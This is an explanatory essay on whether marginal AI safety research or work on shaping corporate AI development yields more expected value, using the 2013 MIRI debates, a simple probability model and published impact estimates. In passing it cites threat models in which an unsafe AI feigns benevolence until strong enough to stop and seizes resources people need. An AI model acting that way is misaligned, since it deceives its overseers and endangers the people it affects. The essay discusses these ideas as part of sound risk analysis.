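# The expected value of marginal AI safety research compared with work on the default course of corporate AI development

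## The question and where it came from

A researcher with one year to give, or a donor with one sum of money, may want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well but not know which work to do or fund. One option is research on how an AI system ought to reason and hold goals, in the hope of having a method for building safe AI by the time it is needed. Another is to assume that no such method will arrive and that companies will build powerful systems for commercial reasons, and to try to change what those companies do through laws, technical standards, public pressure, company policy or agreements between rivals.

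In the early 2010s, people argued over this choice in terms of expected value, mostly in connection with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute. People still use the same few concepts to make the comparison.

### Expected, marginal and counterfactual value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. This method lets people compare a small chance of an enormous benefit with a fairly high chance of a modest one.

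Marginal value is the difference that one more unit of effort makes, given what others already do. Average value is the total result divided by the total effort. If ten lifeguards save 100 swimmers in a summer, the average is ten each, but an eleventh lifeguard may save only one more. One person's year is a marginal unit, so the worth of a research field as a whole is a poor guide to what its next recruit will add. That recruit may add a good deal to a field of a dozen people and close to nothing to a crowded one.

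Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens when a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. A surgeon has almost none if an equally good applicant would have performed the same 200 operations. The degree to which someone else would have done the same work is usually called replaceability. It reduces the value of both options, since another student might have proved the theorem and another campaigner might have got the law passed.

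### Friendly AI and the default trajectory

Friendly AI is advanced AI whose effects on the world are ones people would endorse on reflection. The term is older than "aligned AI", which now largely overlaps with it in meaning, and it originally had a narrower meaning. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) used it for AI whose benevolent motivations stay stable while it improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky is MIRI's co-founder, and the paper was the institute's own statement of its aims. The definition by effects is wider than this definition by motives because it also includes a system with no benevolence, provided that people manage to restrict it to work they would endorse. Under the wider definition, laws and company policies can also help to produce friendly AI.

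Foundational research is technical work on the basic theory of how an AI system should reason, make decisions and hold goals, done without a particular product in mind. The standard example in 2010 was self-modification. An AI that can rewrite its own code might make a million changes in a row, and each one has to leave its goals intact. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of making all million safely would be only about 37 percent. Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore wanted something closer to proof than good odds on each change.

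They thought it might be possible to prove some properties of an AI but not others. Inspecting a chess program can't establish that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but it can show that the program searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Similarly, a theorist might guarantee what an AI is trying to do without guaranteeing that it succeeds. They also had a reason to expect that goals could survive self-modification. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI that correctly foresees the effects of a change to its own goals should refuse the change for the same reason. The AI would still need the right goals to begin with, and they considered human values too complicated to write down as a fixed list. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) describes the programme in lay terms as research into goal systems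 stable enough that an AI could become superintelligent and still act in predictable, human-friendly ways.

The default trajectory is the course AI development takes if companies follow commercial and competitive incentives and nobody makes an extra effort to change it. Trajectory work is effort to change what companies build or how they release it. MIRI's list also included this kind of work. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted better methods for international cooperation and for avoiding an arms race, which might favor the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed. They had little faith in a restrictive global treaty because they thought the benefits and competitive advantages of AI would make it hard to enforce.

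Many people who describe the default also assume that the resulting systems will have goals unconnected to human preferences. That assumption needs testing. Anyone who builds it into the definition settles one of the largest quantities in the comparison before looking at any evidence. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued for it without assuming that the machine would be malicious. They said that many AI designs will tend to maximise some goal, that people need scarce resources to survive, and that a powerful system might have other uses for those resources. They added that an unsafe system might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop, so early good behaviour would prove little.

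Some people outside the institute questioned the claim. On 27 October 2013, MIRI's staff met Jacob Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei to discuss the institute's strategy (MIRI, 2014). Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there (he now runs the AI company Anthropic), and Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt said that developers have a strong incentive to get AI's goals right well before it exceeds human ability, because customers will want it to do complicated things that nobody can specify by hand. Amodei suspected that safety and competence go together to some extent, because many of the AIs that might threaten the world would first make disabling mistakes about how the world works.

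Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but can work without being safe. When a system holds a false belief, its predictions fail and the parts that work properly can notice the error, but a wrong goal makes no predictions that could fail in this way. This difference weakens Amodei's argument. It weakens Steinhardt's less, because a customer can notice a wrong goal and complain even if the machine can't notice it, at least while the machine is weak enough for complaints to matter. Neither side had much evidence in 2013 about how often commercial development would produce wrong goals that nobody caught.

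### The exchange of 2013

Some weeks after that meeting, Chris Hallquist, a blogger and MIRI donor, posted *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. He asked why a small institute should expect to beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI.

He had Yudkowsky's views in mind. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had said that building a mind was confusing, rather than known to be hard. He thought the problem needed bright researchers with the freedom to pursue it, and he was not very afraid of governments, which tended to rely on adding staff and hardware. He later argued that scientific progress depends far more on time than on the number of scientists, so an extra decade is worth much more than extra people.

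Hallquist accepted a mild form of this, that doubling the researchers on a problem rarely solves it twice as fast. But he thought people give individuals too much credit for progress, a habit he named Lone Genius Bias. For example, some people believe Einstein invented the atom bomb, though it took a good deal more basic science after his work, and over 100,000 people in the Manhattan Project. Committees split Nobel Prizes more often than they used to, and single-author scientific papers have nearly vanished. Hallquist concluded that people should be suspicious of any forecast in which a few geniuses make the key innovations.

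His examples are good evidence that large organisations finish large projects, but less direct evidence about a subject where nobody yet agrees what the problems are. One commenter drew a similar distinction, suggesting that additional researchers help most with problems that need several separate insights, while a problem that somebody must understand as a whole may suit an individual.

Either side of the dispute implies that one person giving a year of work would make little difference. If Yudkowsky was right, a small institute had a chance, but an ordinary extra recruit would add very little to it. On Hallquist's view, an extra recruit would add something, but Google could hire a thousand of them. Another commenter argued that good research tends to find funding, so the research that happens only because of one more donation is generally the least valuable. That argument assumes that funders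 can recognise good work, which was a lot to assume for a subject as new and odd as friendly AI.

The most substantial replies came from Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. He agreed with Hallquist that MIRI would probably not build most of a friendly AI itself. (The institute's claim to a "medium probability" of success drew a separate argument the same year, in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*) But he argued that humanity would be better off having more of the research done by the time advanced AI was near, except to the extent that publishing it helped others build unfriendly AI. He added that technical problems attracted very able people, some of whom went on to think about strategy, and that certain strategic questions could be answered only by trying, such as whether friendliness can be added to an arbitrary AI design or must be built in from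 the start. He also argued, in effect, that MIRI was replaceable in strategy research and movement building, which other groups now did well, so it could add more by doing the mathematics.

He expected advanced AI to arrive by the easiest path, which he suspected was to throw engineers and computing power at the problem and assemble a "kludge AI" (a kludge is a clumsy contraption that works). It would combine specialised modules, general learning algorithms and a great deal of hardware, with no deep theory behind it. Evolution had produced human intelligence in much the same way. He did not expect the attempts of 2013 to succeed, but he thought China, the National Security Agency, Google or Goldman Sachs might well succeed with the hardware and researchers of 35 years later. He considered such a design very unlikely to be capable of friendliness, but he saw massive short-term incentives to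 race towards it.

His reason for pessimism is clearer from the October meeting, where he compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who must guarantee how a system will behave start with a different architecture from engineers who only want it to work cheaply. Muehlhauser still hoped that a small group with unusual philosophical skill might build friendly AI before anyone else built the kludge, since companies and agencies did not seem to hire for that skill. One commenter asked why MIRI should be better than IBM at finding people with it, given how hard it is to measure, and nobody in the thread gave a good answer.

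Hallquist inferred that if the kludge was the likely winner, making a kludge safe was perhaps less impossible than outrunning it. Muehlhauser granted that this might be so, and said at least some friendliness research would probably work just as well in that case. He singled out value loading, the problem of getting a system to acquire the values people want it to have. In the same comment he conceded that his institute, MIRI, had not been working on value loading lately, but he called this a temporary anomaly.

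Yudkowsky was more doubtful that any of it would transfer. At the October meeting he said he had never had much hope of handing an arbitrary AI project, decades later, results that would make its system safe. He thought that individual pieces of a conglomerate system might be reusable inside a friendly one, but that nobody could add friendliness to the whole system afterwards. The people running the project would have to care from the beginning. Steinhardt proposed a sliding scale instead. The more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in a project engineers can add it; building it in from the start takes less technical work but much more outreach to the people in charge. On his account, a researcher who shortens the list of things a company must do early and a campaigner who persuades the company to do them early are working on the same problem.

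A commenter in the LessWrong thread also made a short plea for trajectory work, asking whether it would be more effective simply to tell China, the National Security Agency and Goldman Sachs that a successful kludge would kill them along with everyone else. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI had been trying and would keep trying, but that the response so far was "not encouraging". Hallquist thought movement building might offer better returns than technical research at that moment, if it mattered a great deal that people at Google and the Department of Defense took safety seriously, but he said he was not sure.

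Companies, rather than MIRI, went on to build the leading AI systems, and MIRI later changed its strategy. The companies train very large neural networks using enormous amounts of data and computing power, and their engineers only partly understand how the networks work. This is closer to Muehlhauser's kludge than to a worked-out theory of reasoning and goals. A few general learning methods now perform most of the functions he expected from a patchwork of specialised modules, so he was wrong about that detail.

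## How to write the comparison as a calculation

The arguments of 2013 mixed three questions together: how bad the default was, whether more researchers would find a way out of it, and whether companies would use what the researchers found. A formula separates these questions and shows how much each one matters. The formula below is new and was made for this comparison, although two published models resemble it. The numbers in the examples are illustrations rather than estimates.

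### The chance of a friendly outcome

The simplest version allows only two outcomes. If advanced AI is friendly, the future has the value V_F, and if it isn't, the future has the value V_D. With p as the probability of a friendly outcome, the expected value of the future is:

p·V_F + (1 − p)·V_D

The units are arbitrary, because only the ratio between gains affects the choice. On the scale used here, a future with nothing of value in it scores 0 and the friendly one scores 100. V_D could be anywhere below 100, and it would be negative if the default future held more suffering than good. The examples use V_D = 10, so the value gap, V_F − V_D, is 90.

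AI can turn out friendly in two ways. Ordinary commercial development may produce friendly AI with no extra effort, which has probability d. Where ordinary development would fail, researchers may still find a workable method in time (probability s), and the companies building the decisive systems may use it (probability a). So:

p = d + (1 − d)·s·a

If d = 0.3, s = 0.2 and a = 0.5, commercial development goes well by itself in 300 of 1,000 possible futures. It would fail in the other 700, but researchers find a workable method in 140 of those, and companies use it in 70. That makes 370 friendly futures, so p = 0.37. The expected value is 0.37 × 100 + 0.63 × 10, or 43.3.

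The closest published relative is in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies how to improve the long-term future. It compares an action x with a baseline b in which the person wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe (an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential), and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The action's impact is then:

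(P_x − P_b)·K_b + P_x·(K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. This formula omits the gain from making a catastrophe less bad, which is one of the options here. It also treats the probability as a single number, but someone choosing between research and trajectory work needs to know why AI might turn out friendly.

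### What each kind of work adds

Suppose that one more unit of research raises s by a small amount, Δs. The extra chance of a method matters only in futures where ordinary development would fail and companies would use the method, so the gain is:

(1 − d)·a·Δs·(V_F − V_D)

Trajectory work can get companies to use a method that exists, for instance through a law or an industry standard. If it raises a by Δa, the gain is:

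(1 − d)·s·Δa·(V_F − V_D)

Trajectory work can also make an unfriendly outcome less bad, for instance through limits on what AI systems may control. Call this mitigation. If it raises V_D by ΔV_D, the gain arrives in every unfriendly future:

(1 − p)·ΔV_D

In the example, raising s by 0.01 means that 7 more futures in 1,000 have a workable method. Companies use it in half of those 7, and each of these 3.5 futures is worth 90 more than before, so expected value rises by 0.315. Raising a by 0.02 makes companies use the method in 2.8 more of the 140 futures that have one, which adds 0.252. Raising V_D by 0.5 improves 630 futures by 0.5 each, which adds 0.315, the same as the research that raises s.

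The changes Δs, Δa and ΔV_D are counterfactual, so they already account for replaceability. Work counts toward whichever quantities it changes, whatever people call it. A treaty that delays advanced AI by ten years is trajectory work, but it raises s because it gives researchers more time. Steinhardt hoped more technical work would provide methods that engineers can add late in a project. Such a method raises both s and a.

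Setting the gains equal gives the break-even conditions. Research beats adoption work when:

Δs/s > Δa/a

In words, research wins if it increases s by a larger percentage than adoption work increases a. In the example those percentages are 5 and 4. Research beats mitigation when:

a·Δs·(V_F − V_D) > (1 − s·a)·ΔV_D

The probability d cancels out of both conditions because 1 − p equals (1 − d)·(1 − s·a), which makes all three gains proportional to 1 − d. A bad default makes all the work on AI more valuable compared with, say, buying malaria nets, but it does not favour either research or trajectory work over the other.

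### Changing one input at a time

The table gives the three gains after a change to one number, with everything else as in the example.

| Change | Research (s + 0.01) | Adoption work (a + 0.02) | Mitigation (V_D + 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.252 | 0.315 |
| d falls from 0.3 to 0.05 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.428 |
| s rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.315 | 0.504 | 0.280 |
| a falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.252 | 0.343 |
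| a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.567 | 0.252 | 0.287 |
| V_D rises from 10 to 50 | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| V_D falls from 10 to −100 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.315 |
| Research raises s by only 0.005 | 0.158 | 0.252 | 0.315 |

Adoption work has a higher expected value than research when s is above 0.25 or a is below 0.4, and mitigation does when a is below 0.5 or V_D is above 10. The last row matters a lot in practice because nobody can measure Δs directly and published guesses differ widely.

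The row for d shows that expecting a terrible default is not by itself a reason to work on preventing it, contrary to a common intuition. In June 2024 Nathan Barnard made a similar point about existential risk in general, in a comment on *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*. He argued that a high risk lowers the value of the future, and that effort should go to risks people can do something about. Another commenter replied that bigger risks are generally easier to reduce. That may well be true, and a worse default would favour research if it made Δs larger without changing ΔV_D. But anyone making this argument needs evidence about Δs as well as evidence that the default is bad.

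The calculation multiplies research by adoption, so each is worth little where the other is near zero. A theorem that no company would use adds nothing to p, and neither does persuading companies to adopt a method that nobody has found. Yudkowsky doubted that an arbitrary AI project could make good use of his institute's results, which in these terms means he thought a was low for most projects. Anyone who shares that doubt should expect little from research unless somebody also changes who runs the projects or what those people care about.

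Multiplying s and a matters more for large programmes than for small steps. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.6 alone would add 12.6 units, and raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 alone would add about 5. Doing both would add 27.7, about 10 more than the sum of the separate gains.

Research and mitigation each reduce the value of the other. If mitigation raised V_D from 10 to 40, the value gap would shrink from 90 to 60 and the same research would gain 0.21 instead of 0.315. Successful research likewise makes the unfriendly futures that mitigation would improve less likely. A person can still want both, but success in either is a reason to spend less on the other.

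Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), the other published model that resembles this one, approximates the value of the future with a similar product, S × F. S is the probability of surviving the century without losing nearly everything, and F is how good the future is in that case, as a share of the best feasible future. If S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, one percentage point on F is worth eight times as much as one on S because, as with s and a, the value of a point on either factor is proportional to the other factor. Work on S could still be the better choice, because a point on F may take far more resources to gain. Forethought thinks work on F is probably 10 to 100 times less tractable, but also expects it to be more neglected by about the same factor.

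### One person and a whole community

The calculation so far estimates what one more person would add to each kind of work, which isn't enough to determine how many people should do each. The gain usually falls as more people join. *Doing good together*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how a group with shared aims should divide its people. The group should send people to the best area until diminishing returns make it no better than the next best, then start sending people to that one as well. The split is right when one more person would add the same amount in every area.

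Suppose that one more researcher adds 2/n units, where n is the number of researchers already at work, and that one more policy worker adds 1/m units, where m is the number of policy workers. A community of 90 people should then have 60 in research and 30 in policy, because the next recruit adds one thirtieth of a unit in either. If it has 80 and 10 instead, the next recruit adds 0.025 units in research and 0.1 in policy. That person would add four times as much in policy, even though the best split has twice as many people in research.

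The recruit also has no reason to divide the year between policy and research, because joining policy lowers the return there only from 0.1 to about 0.091, still far above the return on research. The community should split its effort, but one person usually does most good by putting everything into whichever option is furthest below its proper share. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* gives the same advice to donors, with Open Phil being the foundation Open Philanthropy. It opens with a thought experiment in which ten people each invest $1 million of a shared pool, and one of them, Alice, wants 70 percent of the pool in stocks and 30 percent in bonds. If the other nine all buy stocks, she should put her whole million into bonds, because the pool will still hold fewer bonds than she wants.

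One exception is a foundation large enough to use up the best opportunities in one area, which has to split its funding between areas, as the community does. A commenter on *Against philanthropic diversification* lists reasons why even a small donor might split, including uncertainty about which moral theory is right and probabilities too vague to express as single numbers. The second reason is fairly strong here, because a careful person might be willing to say only that s lies between 0.02 and 0.4.

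Since a community that divides its effort well gets similar returns from each kind of work, a person's own abilities will often decide which kind they should choose. Forethought's supplement reaches this conclusion about career choice, for a portfolio that mixes work on survival with work on making the future better. In the worked example, someone twice as good at research as the typical recruit raises s by 0.02 instead of 0.01, which breaks the tie with mitigation in favor of research. 80,000 Hours adds that people should compare themselves with the others who could fill the same roles. A good mathematician who is only a fair lobbyist may still do more good by lobbying if the group has plenty of better mathematicians and nobody else who can talk to legislators.

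A person may also do better by spending part of the year finding out which inputs are wrong. Suppose that a is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Its average is 0.5, so research and mitigation tie at 0.315. Someone who learned the true value first would choose mitigation in the low case and gain 0.343, or research in the high case and gain 0.567, for an average of 0.455. Knowing a therefore raises the expected gain by 0.14, which would justify spending up to about 30 percent of the year learning it. Learning d with equal precision would not help with this choice, because d never changes the ranking.

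Information is worth more to a group than to one person, because one member's discovery can redirect everyone else. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough rule, that a community should spend 5 to 30 percent of its resources on learning what to do, through research or by trying new approaches.

### Where the model can mislead

The formula uses two outcomes to represent many. It still holds if V_F and V_D are averages over all the friendly and all the unfriendly futures, but treating those averages as fixed is then risky. A method that a company adopts late and reluctantly may produce a future that barely counts as friendly and is worth much less than 100.

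How much the two-outcome simplification matters depends on how value is distributed across possible futures. Forethought's essay on existential risk rejects a claim it calls Dichotomy, that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or extremely good and that no action can change this. A permanent dictator, for example, could want almost anything, so the resulting society could have almost any value. Future resources may also end up divided between groups with different aims. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a weaker version in which most lasting changes for the worse leave a future less than a tenth as good. If that is right, two outcomes are a fair approximation for many purposes, but not for judging policies that make a good future somewhat better, because the model holds V_F fixed.

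The model also has no term for trajectory work that makes ordinary development safer without a new method, such as passing a liability law that might make companies more careful with the techniques they already have. By definition d excludes this work, but the law would have the same effect as a higher d. Each extra percentage point would be worth (1 − s·a) times the value gap, or 0.81 in the example. That is more than two and a half times the gain from a point on s, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding a method or choosing to use it.

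A more serious problem is that the inputs are not independent. Forethought's supplement gives the example of a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The future is worth 19 percent of the best feasible one if the world is well run and 1 percent if it is badly run, an average of 10 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent in the well-run world and 38 percent in the badly run one. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe is therefore 95 percent likely to live in the badly run world, and the future they save is worth only 1.9 percent on average, about a fifth of the overall average.

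The same thing can happen to research. Suppose that companies are equally likely to be careful, with d = 0.55 and a = 0.9, or careless, with d = 0.05 and a = 0.1. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, as in the worked example. But the careless companies, which are more likely to need the extra method, seldom use it, so the gain from research falls from 0.315 to 0.225. The gain from adoption work stays at 0.252 if it raises a by the same amount in both cases, and the gain from mitigation rises slightly to 0.325. Research therefore drops from joint first place to last.

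Finally, an action can raise one quantity and lower another. In an example from Forethought's essay, a world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero but make all future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value falls from 99 to 95. Whether an action helps or harms can also depend on facts nobody knows yet. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a post on LessWrong, considers a policy that moves power from AI companies to governments. The policy could improve a future in which humanity survived because governments were unusually sensible, and harm one in which humanity survived because governments blundered into a war that stopped AI development.

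Safety research carries this risk too, because companies that feel safer may build more dangerous systems sooner. If a result raised s by 0.01 but lowered d by 0.005 in this way, the expected value of the future would fall by about 0.09.

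## How much one more researcher changes the odds

In the worked example, one unit of research raised s, the chance of finding a workable method in time, by one percentage point. Nobody expects that much from one person. To estimate what one person might add, people usually guess how far all the researchers together could reduce the risk from AI, divide by the number of researchers, and lower the result because someone else might have done the same work.

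Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, estimated in a 2019 conversation that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10 percent, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought a concerted effort by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, could cut the loss to 5 percent. If 1,000 people spent their careers on the effort, each would save an average of 0.005 percent of the future's value, or one part in 20,000. If there is a 70 percent chance that someone equally good would have filled a given person's place, that person's expected contribution falls to 0.0015 percent, or about one part in 67,000. One year of a 20-year career would contribute a twentieth of that.

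These figures are shares of value, but they are close to probabilities if an unfriendly future is worth little. With V_D at 10, a 10 percent loss of value means an 11 percent chance of unfriendly AI. A bigger problem is that Christiano did not divide the gain between research and other work. One of his reasons for optimism was that people might coordinate not to build AI systems that destroy value, so crediting the whole 5 percent to researchers probably counts some trajectory work as research.

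### Why the next researcher adds less than the average

Dividing by 1,000 gives a new recruit an average share, and the true share is probably smaller. Researchers tend to take the most promising problems first, which leaves less for latecomers. A common way to model this is to assume that every doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk. If each doubling removes k percentage points and the field has N people, the next person removes:

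k × log₂((N + 1)/N), or roughly 1.44k/N

When k is 1 and N is 1,000, the reduction is about 0.0014 percentage points, or 14 chances in a million. The table compares the next researcher's effect with the average effect per researcher, counting the reduction as the field grows from one person.

| Researchers in the field | Risk removed so far (points) | Average per researcher | Added by the next researcher |
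|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.010 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.0013 | 0.00014 |

In a field of 1,000 people, the first 500 achieve 90 percent of what all 1,000 do. Dividing the field's total impact by its headcount overstates the impact of one more recruit by a factor of about seven.

The logarithm follows from not knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose the problem might need anything from one researcher to a million, and each order of magnitude seems equally likely. A field of 1,000 then has a 50 percent chance of being big enough, and each doubling adds 5 percentage points to s. The next researcher adds about 0.007 points to s, which raises p by 0.0025 points with the worked example's values for d and a. It would take about 150 more researchers to raise s by one point.

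Returns may not fall smoothly in practice. A team that lacks one kind of specialist can achieve little until it finds one, and that person then adds more than the previous recruit did. Returns also depend on timing. In the same set of interviews, the economist Robin Hanson said it was worth having a few people, "say a hundred", pay attention to AI risk, but that most effort would be wasted until researchers had a concrete design to work on. His reason is weaker now that companies have built systems that researchers can experiment on, though it still counts against theory unconnected to those systems.

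### How many people there are, and who would have done the work anyway

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) provides the best recent count, estimating that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. A commenter thought the newer count was probably a significant underestimate because it omitted dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation, gives yearly growth of 21 percent for technical staff and 30 percent for non-technical staff. At those rates the total would have reached nearly 1,400 by the autumn of 2026. The compilation also cites another overview's figure of $110–130 million for philanthropic funding in 2024, which would not include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

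The two headcounts allow a rough comparison between research and trajectory work. If returns in each are logarithmic, one more person's effect is proportional to the benefit of doubling the field, divided by the number of people already in it. An additional technical researcher therefore reduces risk more than an additional person in trajectory work if doubling the 600 people in technical work would remove more than 1.2 times as much risk as doubling the 500 in trajectory work. That ratio is close to 1, so the headcounts alone give little reason to prefer either. They might give more reason to prefer foundational research, which only some of the 600 do, if its returns diminish separately from those of other technical work.

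None of this yet accounts for replaceability. If a candidate would produce one unit of useful research, and there is a 90 percent chance of an alternative hire who would produce 0.8 units, the post would yield 0.72 units on average without the candidate. The candidate therefore adds 0.28 units if the alternative hire takes an unrelated job instead. If that person does other safety work that nobody else would have done, the field recovers most of the 0.72 units.

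There is little evidence on how easily employers could replace a given safety researcher. Applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, have been growing by about 80 percent a year, while the number of people doing the research has been growing by about 25 percent. This could mean that employers have many good candidates to choose from, which would make each recruit highly replaceable. It could also mean that they reject most applicants as not good enough, which would make a strong candidate hard to replace.

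A person's own ability may matter more than any of these averages. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and a tenth of them are responsible for nine tenths of that reduction. Each person in the top tenth then lowers the risk by 450 chances in a million, and each of the others by fewer than six. A recruit who knows nothing about their own talent can reasonably use the average of 50, but should stop using it after a few years of evidence that they belong to the lower group.

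### What the published estimates say

In 2011, participants at a workshop for LessWrong readers made one of the early attempts to put a figure on a donation, and one of them posted it as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. In their model a single researcher, drawn at random, will have the insight that makes artificial general intelligence possible, and humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously. They put AI risk at 10 percent. They supposed that 100 good papers in the right journals would win over 30 percent of researchers, and that each paper would cost $100,000, about the price of one year of a graduate student's work. The reduction in risk per dollar is then:

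(0.1 × 0.3) / (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

Multiplying this by the 7 billion people then alive gives 21 lives per dollar. The post gives "a little over two", which understates its own result by a factor of ten. Its author found even the smaller figure suspiciously large and looked for a missing penalty that would reduce it by a factor of at least 1,000.

One commenter on the post cut its estimate by a factor of 10 because another researcher might have the same insight before the careful one could turn it into a friendly AI. The commenter cut it by a further factor of 30 because most converts would not be careful in the way that matters. That leaves 0.07 lives saved per dollar, or about $14 per life. Another commenter disputed the 10 percent risk, for which the post gave no argument, and proposed 0.000001 percent. Making only that change to the post's original estimate raises the cost of saving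 a life to about $480,000, and the commenter pointed out that building wells in Africa would then save far more lives per dollar.

Yudkowsky objected to the structure of the model. He pointed out that caring about safety does not give a researcher the knowledge to build a friendly AI. At best, he said, such a person would retire from the field, and the next in line would destroy the world a little later. The model in effect sets s to 1 and accounts only for how many developers would want to use a safe method. If caring were enough, Yudkowsky said, he would put practically all his effort into public relations and academia. A third commenter pointed out that the random draw was also too optimistic, because competition favours whoever cuts corners, which makes a reckless project more likely than a careful one to finish first.

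A few years later the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, proposed building a model of the marginal value of extra resources in AI safety. The model would account for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive and how it would work. The group expected direct safety work to be best if the technology was close, and theory and capacity-building if it was distant.

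In 2015 the group also published an interactive tool, introduced in *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* The tool uses a method developed by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked there. Users estimate the existential risk from highly capable AI, given all the safety work that people will do; the eventual size of the safety research community; and the share of bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert. If a user answers 10 percent, 2,000 people and 5 percent, multiplying the two percentages and dividing by the number of people gives a 1 in 400,000 chance that joining the community averts a catastrophe.

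The tool's makers expected its answers to be right only to "within a few orders of magnitude". They proposed comparing those answers with an even share of the influence that people alive today have over the future, which may be a great deal of influence in total. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, so an even share is about one part in 10 billion. If a career in AI safety is much less likely than that to avert catastrophe, there are probably better ways to use one's share. This test is sensible for deciding whether to work on AI at all, but it is too easy to help in choosing between research and trajectory work, because both will pass it by a wide margin on most people's numbers.

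One user complained that the tool divides by the eventual size of the field, even though the earliest work is worth the most per person, because adding more people later can't always speed up the research. The reply was that accounting for the timing of the work probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten, because a field that is larger at the end was probably larger along the way too.

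A more recent calculation shows how easily an input can go wrong. In April 2026 a university student posted a career calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its default settings assumed a 0.75 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and that each doubling of research effort would cut that chance by a twentieth. They also assumed a 30 percent chance that a new researcher would do work nobody equally good would otherwise have done, and counted 90 billion present and future people. On these settings, a new graduate who joined the field would do as much good as someone giving $5.1 million a year to the charities GiveWell recommends.

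The student had attributed the 0.75 percent to the forecasting group Samotsvety. In May a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 figure was actually 25 percent. The student could not say where the 0.75 percent had come from, warned that other numbers might also be wrong, and now stands by the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. That use is reasonable, because understating the risk weakens the case for safety work. But an input was wrong by a factor of 33 and the result looked no less plausible, because there is no record of averted catastrophes to check it against.

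In its models of training programmes and academic events, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, counts "quality-adjusted research years" instead of estimating risk. One such year is a year of a research scientist's time, weighted by the person's ability and the relevance of their topic. The centre reasons that the number of researchers a programme reaches, and what they later study, are easier to find out than any effect on the chance of catastrophe.

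Its results still vary widely. In the models, Atlas, a $9 million programme, produces 43 research years, or 4.7 per million dollars, while a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, produces 150, or 29,000 per million. The figure for the social event is hard to believe and must rest on guesses about how many guests changed their research topic afterwards. The centre warns readers not to take its numbers out of context.

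In its models, research also loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay, because early work shapes a young field. At that rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, because researchers will have better systems to study, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 years of research done eight years from now. The two estimates differ by a factor of 26 over eight years, the time it takes a student to finish a doctorate.

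The centre acknowledges that the measure gives no value to the labour of politicians or lobbyists, which is a worse problem when choosing between research and trajectory work. For example, a law that made every company adopt an existing safety method would score zero.

### Why the answers differ by orders of magnitude

Most of these estimates multiply four or five uncertain numbers, so moderate disagreements about the inputs can produce enormous differences in the result. The two cases below use the same logarithmic formula. In the first row, 0.38 percent is the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 that superforecasters (people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions) gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 25 percent is the corrected Samotsvety figure. The other inputs are illustrative.

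| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.38% | 25% |
| Share of that risk removed by doubling the field | 3% | 10% |
| People in the field | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody equally good would do the work | 10% | 80% |
| **Chance that one more person averts a catastrophe** | **1 in 600 million** | **1 in 35,000** |

The high case is about 17,500 times the low one. The risk estimates alone differ by a factor of 66, partly because they address different questions, as a catastrophe need not cause extinction. AI experts in the same tournament put the chance of extinction at 3 percent, eight times the superforecasters' figure, after the two groups had discussed it at length.

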